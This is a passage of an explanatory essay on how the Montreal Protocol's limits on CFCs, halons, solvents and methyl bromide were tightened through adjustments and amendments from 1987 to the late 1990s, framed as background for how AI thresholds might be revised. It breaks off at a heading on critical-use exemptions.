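# How the Montreal Protocol's limits tightened over time, and whether AI thresholds could do the same

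## The 1987 treaty and its rules for changing the limits

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is an international treaty that limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments adopted it in Montreal on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. The first limits required developed countries to freeze and then halve their use of five chemicals, and to freeze their use of three more. Since then, the 198 parties, including the European Union, have changed the limits on listed chemicals in seven rounds and amended the treaty five times. The most recent amendment, in 2016, added gases that warm the climate but do not deplete ozone. In November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that services the treaty, put the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%.

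AI companies and governments have begun to set loosely similar limits, which trigger extra safeguards or rules when an AI system exceeds a certain level of ability or amount of training computation. They set these thresholds on incomplete evidence and will have to decide how to change them as more comes in. The Protocol's parties have nearly four decades of experience with such decisions, including cases where they weakened a limit, broke it or left it unchanged. How much of that experience applies to AI depends a good deal on the details, starting with what governments promised in 1987 and the terms on which they could revise it.

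### The chemicals and the first agreement

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it sits in the stratosphere, very roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Less ozone there means more ultraviolet light at the ground. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, lists the expected harms in *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) as more skin cancers and cataracts, weakened immune systems, and damage to crops, animals and ocean ecosystems.

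Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn and they react with almost nothing near the ground, which is why industry liked them and also why they are a problem. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so over some years they drift up into the stratosphere, where the ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off a chlorine atom. That atom then reacts in two steps:

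Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and then loses it to a free oxygen atom, which produces two molecules of ordinary oxygen and leaves the chlorine unchanged. A single chlorine atom can repeat this thousands of times before another reaction stops it. Halons, used mainly to put out fires, contain bromine, which destroys ozone more efficiently per atom than chlorine does. The common CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades or longer, so the damage continues long after production stops.

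Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published their warning about CFCs in 1974, but acting on it looked expensive. In *Montreal Protocol at 30*, Birmpili (2018) counts thousands of products across 240 sectors that relied on ozone-depleting substances, including refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam, hair spray and solvents for cleaning computer parts. Birmpili, who headed the Ozone Secretariat at the time of writing, adds that in the 1980s substitutes did not exist or looked too costly, and that some of the main industries opposed any controls.

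The first international agreement on the ozone layer, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, contained no limits. Its parties promised to cooperate on research and monitoring and to exchange information. They also promised to control harmful activities, but only "should it be found" that an activity harms the ozone layer or is likely to, in the words of the Centre for International Law's text of the *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. The Convention also created a regular conference of the parties, which could adopt protocols, separate treaties with their own duties. In the same year, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin published evidence that a hole in the ozone layer was opening over Antarctica every spring. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later.

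### What developed countries promised in 1987

The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, as published in the Official Journal of the European Communities (1988), lists eight "controlled substances" in an annex, with five CFCs in one group and three halons in another. Each country's limits are percentages of its baseline, the amounts it produced and consumed in 1986.

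| In force from | Five CFCs, as a share of 1986 | Three halons, as a share of 1986 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 1989 | 100% | no limit |
| January 1992 | 100% | 100% |
| July 1993 | 80% | 100% |
| July 1998 | 50% | 100% |

The treaty defines "consumption" as production plus imports minus exports. A firm that uses up an old stockpile therefore adds nothing to consumption, and a country that makes CFCs and exports all of them has production but no consumption. From 1993, exports to countries outside the treaty were no longer subtracted. The treaty limited both production and consumption, but a producing country could exceed its production cap by 10% of its 1986 output, or 15% at the last step, to supply developing countries or to take over production from another party's plants.

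Another concession let countries with plants already under construction add the output of those plants to their 1986 baseline, on certain conditions. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per head a year could delay every step by ten years, provided they stayed under that figure. They would then measure their cuts from their average use in 1995–1997 or from 0.3 kilograms per head, whichever was lower, so they could increase their use before the limits applied to them. The Multilateral Fund, through which richer parties pay these countries' extra costs, came only in 1990.

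The percentages apply to each group of chemicals as a whole, so the parties needed a common unit. They used ozone depletion potential (ODP), the amount of ozone a tonne of a chemical destroys relative to a tonne of CFC-11. In the 1987 annex, CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114 have an ODP of 1.0, CFC-113 has 0.8 and CFC-115 has 0.6. Each country multiplies its tonnage of each chemical by that chemical's ODP and adds up the results for the group.

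Take a country that used 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986. Its baseline is

100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140 ODP-tonnes,

and a 50% cut leaves it 70. It can divide the 70 as it likes. If CFC-113 is hard to replace, say because the country has a large electronics industry that cleans circuit boards with it, the country can keep all 50 tonnes (40 ODP-tonnes) and cut CFC-11 to 30 tonnes. It could even raise CFC-113 to 87.5 tonnes by giving up CFC-11 altogether. The treaty fixes the total damage from the group and leaves each government to find the cheapest way of getting there.

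That freedom applied only within a group. A country could not cut halons instead of CFCs, or the reverse. This mattered because halon-1301 has an ODP of 10, so if the groups had been combined, cutting one tonne of it would have offset ten tonnes of CFC-11.

The ODPs were estimates, to be revised periodically under a footnote in the annex. The negotiators had no figure for one of the halons and wrote "to be determined". The Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, a consolidated treaty text that includes changes up to 2018, lists that halon's ODP as 6.0. The other seven values are the same as in 1987.

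The preamble named the elimination of ozone-depleting substances as the "ultimate objective". The schedule cut CFCs only by half and did not cut halons, so any further cuts would have to be made through the revision procedure.

### How the parties change a limit

Article 2.9 governs changes to the limits on chemicals that are already listed, which are called adjustments. Adjustments start from an assessment of the limits, which Article 6 requires the parties to make in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using "available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information". At least a year before each assessment, the parties convene panels of experts, who have a year to report. There are now three panels, covering science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The science panel's next four-yearly assessment was due at the end of 2026, according to the International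 Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

The panels report to the parties but cannot change a limit themselves. The parties also decide who sits on the panels and what they study. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, for example, the parties restructured one of the technology panel's committees and cut the reporting duties of two others to once every two years, as the Ozone Secretariat reported. Article 2.9 makes the assessments the basis for any adjustment, but it uses the word "may", so the parties don't have to act on them. An alarming assessment guarantees only that the subject will come before them.

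The secretariat must then send the proposed change to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, they can vote. The present rule, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, requires support from two-thirds of the parties present and voting, a majority of the developing-country parties among them, and a majority of the others.

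Developing countries as a group can veto a proposal, and so can the other parties. Suppose that 150 parties vote, 110 of them developing countries and 40 not. A proposal needs 100 votes in all, including at least 56 from developing countries and at least 21 from the others. If every developing country and half of the others vote in favour, the proposal fails despite a vote of 130 to 20.

Under the 1987 rule, a vote to change the limits needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those parties had to account for at least half of the total consumption of the controlled substances. A few heavy users could therefore block a change that everyone else wanted, while developing countries, which used little, could block one only if enough of them voted against it. The parties later replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developing and developed countries.

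After the parties adopt an adjustment, the depositary (the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records) notifies them. Six months after the notice, the adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. No national parliament has to approve it, and the treaty does not permit reservations. These rules are stricter than the Vienna Convention's default for new technical annexes, which lets a party opt out by objecting in writing within six months.

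In practice, adjustments take effect somewhat more than six months after the vote, because the six months are counted from the notice. The parties agreed the first adjustments in London on 29 June 1990, and the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) gives 7 March 1991 as the date they took effect, a little over eight months later. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* shows that the adjustments of November 1992 became binding in September 1993, after about ten months. The United Nations' notice to the parties, *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), gives 5 August 1996 as the date for the adjustments agreed on 7 December 1995. About eight to ten months is still very quick for a change in binding international law that covers every party.

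Adding a chemical to the treaty requires an amendment under Article 2.10, which is slower than adjusting an existing limit. The parties follow the Vienna Convention's procedure, which requires six months' notice and a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus. Governments must then ratify the amendment. It takes effect ninety days after two-thirds of the Protocol's parties have ratified it, unless it sets a different number, as the 2016 amendment did by requiring only twenty. It binds only the parties that have ratified it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that by November 2025, 197 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified each of the four older amendments, but only 169 had ratified the 2016 one. The other 29 were still outside its limits nine years after its adoption.

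In 1990, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/16*, the parties asked for a review of the Convention's amendment rule with a view to speeding up amendments. Two years later, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/5*, they accepted a recommendation that this was unnecessary and dropped the idea.

That may have been easier to accept because the slow step, ratification, is needed only once for each chemical. Once an amendment lists a substance, later changes to its limits are adjustments, which need no ratification. A government that ratifies an amendment therefore agrees both to its limits and to any that the other parties later adopt under the voting rules. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists rounds in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018, and the Secretariat's *Amendments* lists amendments in 1990, 1992, 1997, 1999 and 2016. In four of those years,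 the parties did both at the same meeting.

Nothing in these rules forbids loosening the limits, such as by setting a later deadline or a higher percentage, although the phrase "further adjustments and reductions" in Article 2.9 could be read as meaning only cuts. Article 2.10 expressly covers removing a substance from the treaty. The parties can also revise the ODPs, which changes the real limits without changing any percentage. If they lowered the ODP of CFC-113 from 0.8 to 0.6, the country in the example above would have a baseline of 130 and an allowance of 65. Its 50 tonnes of CFC-113 would use only 30 of that allowance, so it could use 35 tonnes of CFC-11 instead of 30.

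The 1987 text allowed the parties to cancel its most ambitious step, a 50% cut. The cut would apply "unless the Parties decide otherwise", which required a vote of two-thirds of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of their total consumption. An ordinary adjustment needed parties representing only half of that consumption, so the cut was harder to cancel than to deepen.

The treaty favors tighter limits because of its schedule, since the voting rules are the same in both directions. A party that wants to loosen or tighten a limit has to persuade two-thirds of the others, and if it fails, the existing text stands. For CFCs, the text already included cuts in 1993 and 1998, so the limits would have fallen even in a deadlock. For halons, it included only a freeze, so a deadlock would have capped use at its 1986 level indefinitely.

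Article 2.11, part of the treaty since 1987, allows any party to take "more stringent measures" than the treaty requires, so a government that wants to move faster does not have to wait for the others.

### Trade, non-compliance and withdrawal

Article 4 restricts trade with countries that have not joined. The 1987 text required each party to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and later to ban imports of listed products that contained them. The parties also had to study whether they could ban imports of goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, which would have affected much of the electronics trade. They have since extended the bans to exports and to the substances added later. A non-party is exempt if a meeting of the parties finds that it complies fully with the limits and has supplied the data to show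 it. Because a country can belong to the treaty without accepting every amendment, the current text treats a country that has not accepted the limits on a particular substance as a non-party for trade in that substance.

The 1987 treaty left the parties to work out a procedure for handling non-compliance, which they adopted in 1992 and revised in 1998. Under the 1998 version, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), a case can start when another party complains and supplies supporting information, when the secretariat notices a problem in the reported data, or when a country reports itself. An Implementation Committee of ten parties, elected for two years with geographical balance in mind, looks into the causes and seeks "an amicable solution". It can gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation. The committee makes recommendations to the full meeting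 of the parties, which decides how to respond. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists the possible responses, which range from help with data, technology and money, through cautions, to suspending a party's rights under the treaty, including its rights to trade and to funding.

Countries do sometimes report their own breaches. In 2025 Israel told the committee that its 2024 consumption of HCFCs, a weaker class of ozone-depleting chemicals, had exceeded its limit of 1.6 ODP-tonnes and that it was preparing a plan to return to compliance, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *List of implementation committee recommendations*. Governments also seem to care who sits on the committee. The parties did not settle a dispute over one Eastern European seat at their 2025 meeting, so they had to meet again in Bangkok in July 2026 to fill the vacancies. UNEP's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting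 of the Parties* (2026) shows that once the regional group had agreed on Azerbaijan, the whole meeting took fifty minutes.

Under the current Article 19, a party may give written notice of withdrawal at any time after it has been subject to the first CFC limit for four years. The withdrawal takes effect a year after the depositary receives the notice, or later if the party chooses. This is the only complete way out for a government that loses a vote on an adjustment. But an adjustment normally becomes binding six months after notification, so a country that gives notice on the day it hears of the new limit will still be bound by it for about half a year. Once the country has left, the remaining parties must treat it as a non-party and stop trading the controlled substances with it.

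## CFCs and halons, 1987 to 1992: from a partial cut to a ban

The parties first used the adjustment procedure in London in June 1990 and used it again in Copenhagen in November 1992. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs from July 1998. The London meeting replaced that with a complete phase-out by 2000, and the Copenhagen meeting moved the end date to 1996. Between 1987 and 1992, scientists found worse damage to the ozone layer, and the expected cost of replacing CFCs fell. The effects of these two changes on the parties' decisions are hard to separate, although the order of events helps a little.

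### What scientists learned in 1987 and 1988

When governments adopted the treaty, scientists had not yet agreed on what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. They had expected chlorine to thin the ozone layer gradually, but the speed and size of the Antarctic loss did not match that expectation (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Some researchers blamed industrial chlorine, while others blamed natural causes, such as a change in the winds that brought up ozone-poor air from below.

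NASA and its partners were testing these explanations while the diplomats were finishing the text. In August and September 1987 they flew two aircraft from Punta Arenas, in southern Chile, into the ring of winds that isolates the air over Antarctica in winter. James Anderson's group at Harvard had built an instrument to measure chlorine monoxide (ClO), which forms when chlorine reacts with ozone. If chlorine was destroying the ozone, ClO should be high where ozone was low, but there was no reason to expect that pattern if the winds were responsible. By mid-September, ClO was rising to more than a hundred times its usual level as the plane crossed into the isolated air, and ozone was dropping steeply there. The team announced its first results about two weeks after the signing in Montreal.

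Later work explained why the loss was so much worse over Antarctica. Clouds that form only in extreme cold convert chlorine from inactive compounds into forms that sunlight can break apart, so the damage starts when the sun returns in spring. The Arctic is usually just slightly too warm for this to happen on the same scale.

In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a large group of scientists that NASA had assembled, reported on ozone outside Antarctica. *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT), gives the panel's main result as an ozone loss of 1.7 to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere. This loss was small compared with the Antarctic one, but it was measured rather than forecast by a model, and it was over latitudes where much of the world's population lives. In September, three months before the Protocol entered into force, Lee Thomas, head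 of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), cited the panel when he said for the first time that countries must go beyond the Protocol, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

### Why Du Pont gave up CFCs

The American company Du Pont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, with more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s. It promised then to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. In February 1988 three US senators asked it to stop, and in early March its chairman refused. Three weeks later, with the Trends Panel's report now public, the company announced that it would stop production as substitutes became available.

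It gave no timetable at first. Company officials said substitutes for the main uses, chiefly refrigeration, were at least five years away (Los Angeles Times, *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*). Some customers moved faster. Within weeks, 15 makers of foam food containers agreed to switch by the end of the year (Los Angeles Times, *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*).

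In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas wrote that the company was responding to recent scientific advances, aimed for a total phase-out by the turn of the century, and wanted governments to start the treaty's assessment process at once. Du Pont, the largest producer, was therefore asking for tighter limits before the existing ones took effect.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that Du Pont was also pursuing its economic interests. A consumer boycott of CFC aerosols in the 1970s, followed by a US ban, had left American producers with too much capacity. CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade, and the two main CFCs made little profit. Du Pont had identified several possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but the safe ones cost more to make, and no customer would pay extra while CFCs were on sale. The company stopped the research in the early 1980s. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* attributes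 that decision to the Reagan administration's lack of interest in regulation, whereas Du Pont blamed the market. The two explanations are nearly the same, since only regulation could have created a market for the substitutes.

A worldwide limit would change this. Du Pont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. Making them required difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars in plant, which would keep most competitors out. Customers could bear the increase because CFCs made up a small part of the cost of their products. If a refrigerator costs $600 and contains $2 worth of CFCs, for example, a tenfold price rise adds $18, or 3%. The limit had to be international, or foreign producers would go on selling cheap CFCs. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, later quoted a Du Pont manager as saying that the industry makes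 its money "at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

Some observers have suggested that expiring CFC patents were behind the decision. Company officials denied this to Maxwell and Briscoe. A denial from an interested party is weak evidence, but the commercial argument doesn't depend on the patents.

The commercial argument explains Du Pont's position in 1986 better than its decision in 1988. In 1986 two of its scientists modelled growing production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. The company then supported a worldwide limit, though it wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years. All the commercial reasons for a limit already existed then, and still existed in early March 1988, when the chairman refused to stop making CFCs. The new factor later that month was the Trends Panel's finding. Profits from substitutes probably explain why Du Pont could afford to give up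 CFCs, and the finding explains why it announced this when it did.

The company also did not support every proposal for a faster phase-out. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects industry warnings about regulation.

### The London schedule

A political agreement was already forming when the treaty's expert panels published their first reports in 1989. At their first meeting, in Helsinki that May, the parties had declared that they would phase out CFCs by 2000 at the latest.

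The head of the World Meteorological Organization summarised the science in London a year later (UNEP, *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 1990). The assessment had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone losses. It had also established that ozone over the middle latitudes of both hemispheres had declined measurably during the previous two decades. Stations in central Europe and Canada showed a loss of nearly 0.5% a year.

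The technology review concluded that countries could cut the five original CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. In the summer of 1988, by contrast, The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* had described users who knew of no alternative as efficient and durable as the existing chemicals and feared that a full phase-out would strand equipment already in service. The review made it much harder to argue that a ban was technically impossible, though it did not show that replacement would be cheap.

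In London, Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), said that expert committees now accepted that a freeze and a halving would not save the ozone layer. The reason is mostly arithmetic. CFCs leave the atmosphere slowly, so the amount there keeps rising as long as emissions exceed removal. In 1986, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from accumulating. If so, nature was removing about 15 units for every 100 that people emitted. The yearly gain in the atmosphere would then be roughly:

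100 − 15 = 85 units with no cut,

50 − 15 = 35 units after a 50% cut,

15 − 15 = 0 units after an 85% cut.

Halving production would slow the build-up by about three-fifths but would not stop it. More is removed each year as the amount in the atmosphere grows, so it would eventually level off, but only at more than three times the 1986 amount. This estimate assumes that everything produced is emitted immediately and that every country makes the cut, although the 1987 treaty let developing countries wait ten years.

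Part of the case for a deeper cut was available before anyone signed the treaty, and EPA officials had been asking for much more than a halving since 1986. EPA's *International Treaties and Cooperation about the Protection of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* attributes the later changes to new data that showed worse damage than expected, which is true but incomplete.

The parties adopted the new schedule by consensus on 29 June 1990. UNEP's *Annex I* (1990) limits the five CFCs to 50% of 1986 levels from 1995, 15% from 1997 and zero from 2000. Halons, which the 1987 text had only frozen, would fall to 50% in 1995 and zero in 2000, except for essential uses with no adequate alternative. Producers could exceed the limits by 10% of their 1986 output, or 15% after the phase-out, to supply developing countries.

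The London changes loosened the limit for eighteen months before tightening it. The new paragraphs replaced the 20% cut due in July 1993 and kept the freeze in place until the end of 1994. A country with a baseline of 100 could therefore consume 100 a year from July 1993 to December 1994, instead of the 80 allowed by the 1987 text, a gain of 30 units over the whole period. In 1995 the London limit was 50, which was 30 below the 1987 limit, so by the end of that year the two schedules had allowed the same total. All of the benefit from the London changes came after 1995.

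The total matters because CFCs last for decades, so a tonne from 1994 does nearly as much damage as a tonne from 1999. One environmental group at the meeting estimated that the proposals would allow 17 million tonnes of CFCs before the phase-out was complete. Thirteen governments, including Australia, Canada and West Germany, were also dissatisfied and declared that they would phase out CFCs by 1997. The European Commission said that it had accepted the schedule reluctantly and wanted it reopened. The text already committed the parties to a review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". Those terms created a presumption in favour of tighter limits, which Article 6 of the treaty does not contain.

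The parties also adopted an amendment that extended the protocol to the remaining CFCs, carbon tetrachloride (a solvent also used to make CFCs) and methyl chloroform (a solvent for cleaning metal and electronics).

### The bargain with India and China

The London limits would bind only countries that had joined. Tolba told the meeting that the 60 parties accounted for over 90% of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. He also said that two of the countries still outside, by which he must have meant China and India, had over a third of the world's people.

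China and India still used small amounts of CFCs and halons, but the worry was that their use would grow. Outside the treaty, they would face no limit. Even inside it, a developing country could use up to 0.3 kilograms per head each year during its ten-year delay in meeting the treaty's limits. For the two countries' roughly two billion people, that allowed 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the whole world used in 1986.

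Developing countries had reasons to hold back. Rich countries had done most of the damage, and their companies owned most of the substitutes. One delegate in London complained that the treaty called for developing countries to keep their use 70% below that of developed ones. Another objected that rich countries had passed laws to stop the transfer of ozone-destroying technology while claiming they could not guarantee the transfer of its replacements.

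The amendment offered them money on fairly strict terms. In the Ozone Secretariat's text, a new Article 10 creates the Multilateral Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, in addition to existing aid. An incremental cost is the extra expense that the treaty causes. If a refrigerator factory would cost $10 million to build for CFCs and $12 million to build for a substitute, the Fund pays the $2 million difference. A committee of fourteen governments, seven donors and seven recipients, would run the Fund, and the donors could not outvote the recipients.

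A new paragraph in Article 5 states that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" the funding and the transfer of technology. A country that can't meet a limit because the help was inadequate may notify the secretariat, and the parties must take up the matter at their next meeting. In the meantime, they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against that country. The clause gave developing countries some leverage over the donors, who would put the treaty at risk if they stopped paying.

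The Fund began with a three-year budget of $160 million, which would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. Britain similarly pledged at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. One large potential contributor agreed on condition that the Fund created no new bureaucracy and set no precedent for other negotiations.

After the parties adopted the amendment, India's representative said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. She said she would recommend it to her government, and China's representative said much the same. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Stricter trade restrictions on non-parties were about to take effect, which gave both countries another reason to join besides the money. But both had made their position on funding clear before the London meeting, and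 they joined soon after getting it.

By October 1992 the interim Fund had approved 60 projects to eliminate more than 30,000 tonnes of consumption, or 20% of the total for its developing-country parties, according to UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992). But many contributions were badly in arrears, and some governments would not commit themselves beyond 1993. The parties nonetheless set up a permanent Fund, which replaced the interim one in 1993.

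### The Arctic winter of 1992 and the Copenhagen schedule

Leading firms made their first large cuts in use before the treaty entered into force, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* by Andersen, Rockström and colleagues. In October 1991, after new UN findings that ozone loss was advancing faster than expected, Du Pont brought its phase-out dates forward to 1994 for halons and 1996 for CFCs (*Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*, Los Angeles Times, 1991). Twenty-one months earlier, it had told Congress that a 1996 deadline would be severely disruptive. Either the company had exaggerated or the cost of a phase-out had fallen quickly, and there is independent evidence for at least the second.

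That winter NASA flew the same kind of mission in the north as it had in Antarctica, and in January 1992 its aircraft measured record levels of chlorine monoxide over eastern Canada and New England. The agency warned in February that an ozone hole could open over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Within days President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would end production of CFCs by the close of 1995. The measurements were sound, but no Arctic hole appeared that spring, because the stratosphere warmed before the chlorine could destroy enough ozone to form one. Politicians kept the earlier date anyway.

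Robert Watson, who chaired the assessment panels, presented the evidence to the parties in Copenhagen in November. He said ozone depletion was significantly more serious than in 1990 and that large losses over the Arctic were possible in winter and spring. Even if every country followed the London schedule, chlorine in the atmosphere would rise from about 3.5 parts per billion to more than 4 around 2000.

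He had better news about technology. The phase-out was running about three years ahead of the London schedule and costing much less than the panels had estimated in 1989. Countries could end their use of CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform between 1995 and 1997. They could stop making halons by 1995 or earlier if they set up banks of existing halon. Fire services could draw on these banks after production ended, since recycled material does not count towards the limits.

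The parties chose dates at the early end of what Watson had called feasible. UNEP's *Annex I* (1992) limits the five original CFCs to 25% of 1986 levels from 1994 and zero from 1996, and cuts halons to zero from 1994. Du Pont, the most important producer, had announced the same years in 1991. The new limits required little that it had not already planned, and they held its competitors to the same dates.

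The table follows a developed country that consumed 100 units of the five CFCs in 1986 and uses everything the limits allow.

| Year | 1987 text | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1993 | 100 a year, then 80 a year from July | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 80 a year, then 50 a year from July | 15 | 0 |
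| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The 1987 text, as printed in the British government's Treaty Series No. 19 (1990), lowers the limit to 50% on 1 July 1998, so the country could use about 65 units in that calendar year. Summaries often leave out the July start and give the limit for 1998 as 50%. The country could use 15 units that year under London and none under Copenhagen. From 1993 to 2000 it could consume about 575 units under the 1987 text, 345 under London and 150 under Copenhagen. After 2000 the 1987 text would have kept allowing 50 units a year indefinitely.

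At the same meeting, the parties also adjusted the limits on the solvents and the remaining CFCs, according to the Ozone Secretariat's text. The London Amendment had entered into force only three and a half months earlier, and none of its limits applied yet.

| Chemicals and baseline year | 1987 text | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halons (1986) | 100% from 1992 | 100% from 1992, 50% from 1995, zero from 2000 | 100% from 1992, zero from 1994 |
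| Other CFCs (1989) | no limit | 80% from 1993, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | 80% from 1993, 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |
| Carbon tetrachloride (1989) | no limit | 15% from 1995, zero from 2000 | 15% from 1995, zero from 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform (1989) | no limit | 100% from 1993, 70% from 1995, 30% from 2000, zero from 2005 | 100% from 1993, 50% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

Methyl chloroform's end date moved up by nine years, more than any other chemical's. Methyl chloroform stays in the atmosphere for only about five years, so cutting its use lowers atmospheric chlorine quickly. Watson had named it as one of the two chemicals whose control would do most to limit ozone loss over the next decade or two.

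The Copenhagen meeting also widened the exceptions to the phase-out, which the London text had allowed only for halons. The parties could now permit continued production of CFCs and the solvents for any use they agreed was essential, and they dropped the condition that halons could be exempted only where no adequate alternative existed. An environmental group at the meeting called this a loophole that could keep production going for the foreseeable future. In practice, the parties used it mainly to allow small amounts of CFCs for asthma inhalers. The exception may have made the early dates easier to accept, since no government had to be certain in 1992 that every use would have a replacement by 1996.

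Developing countries mostly supported faster cuts by others, but they wanted guaranteed supplies at affordable prices in the meantime. They also objected to any automatic change to their own deadlines, and the parties left that question to a review in 1995.

### What each version would have done to chlorine in the stratosphere

*Twenty Questions & Answers About the Ozone Layer* (Salawitch, McBride and colleagues, 2022), written for the Scientific Assessment Panel, compares the successive versions of the treaty by equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine. This measure combines the chlorine and bromine that reach the stratosphere into one figure and gives bromine more weight. The comparison is in the chapter on the Protocol, which the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publishes as *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*

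With no treaty and emissions growing by 3% a year, the measure reaches nearly ten times its 1980 value by the mid-2050s, and harmful ultraviolet radiation at the ground roughly doubles by mid-century. The 1987 limits slow the growth substantially and the London limits slow it further, but chlorine still rises over the long run under both. The projection turns downwards only with the Copenhagen changes. The actual figure peaked in 1998, and Salawitch and colleagues expect it to return to its 1980 value around 2066.

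The 1990 London agreement ended CFC use in developed countries by 2000, but this was not enough, because developing countries had ten years longer and other chlorine and bromine compounds remained uncontrolled. The projections date from 2007, so they draw on knowledge of emissions that the parties did not have at the time. But Watson's 1992 warning was consistent with them for the years to 2000.

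The improvement from the London projection to the Copenhagen one reflects both earlier end dates for CFCs, halons and solvents and new limits on other chemicals. At Copenhagen the parties adopted their first limits on HCFCs, which were replacing CFCs in many uses, and on the pesticide methyl bromide.

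## Methyl bromide: an earlier deadline weakened by exemptions

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil before planting to kill fungi, insects and nematodes (tiny worms that attack roots). World production for agriculture was about 76,000 tonnes in 1991 (Congressional Research Service, 2004). By then farmers had relied on it for decades to grow fruit, vegetables, ornamental plants and nursery stock (Osteen, 2000, *Economic Implications of the Methyl Bromide Phaseout*). Warehouses and food mills also used it to protect stored goods.

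Each molecule of methyl bromide contains a bromine atom, and some of the gas reaches the stratosphere. The treaty gives it an ODP of 0.6. Like methyl chloroform, it leaves the atmosphere quickly, most of it within about a year, which made it an attractive target in 1992. But the oceans and some plants also emit methyl bromide, and scientists were unsure how much of the total came from farms. CFC makers could not use this uncertainty as an objection, because CFCs have no natural source.

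### From a freeze to a 2005 phase-out

At Copenhagen in 1992, the parties agreed to freeze developed countries' consumption of methyl bromide at its 1991 level from 1995. US regulations of December 1993 went further, banning production and imports for domestic use from 2001, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. American growers therefore faced a ban that their foreign competitors did not, which gave the US government a reason to want a tighter treaty limit.

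In Vienna in December 1995, the parties first agreed to phase out methyl bromide. Developed countries would cut consumption by 25% from 2001 and 50% from 2005, and end it in 2010. At the same meeting, the parties commissioned a study of a possible exemption for "critical" agricultural uses (Ozone Secretariat, *Decisions on critical-use exemptions*).

In Montreal in September 1997, the parties brought the phase-out forward by five years. Their *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* (1997) required cuts of 25% from 1999, 50% from 2001 and 70% from 2003, and a complete phase-out from 2005. Developing countries, which had previously agreed only to a freeze, would cut by 20% from 2005 and reach zero in 2015. Both phase-outs exempted uses that the parties agreed were critical.

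In 1998 Congress delayed the US ban from 2001 to 2005 to match the treaty. The 1997 adjustment therefore tightened the limit for most developed countries, while American growers got four more years to use methyl bromide.

### The test for a critical use

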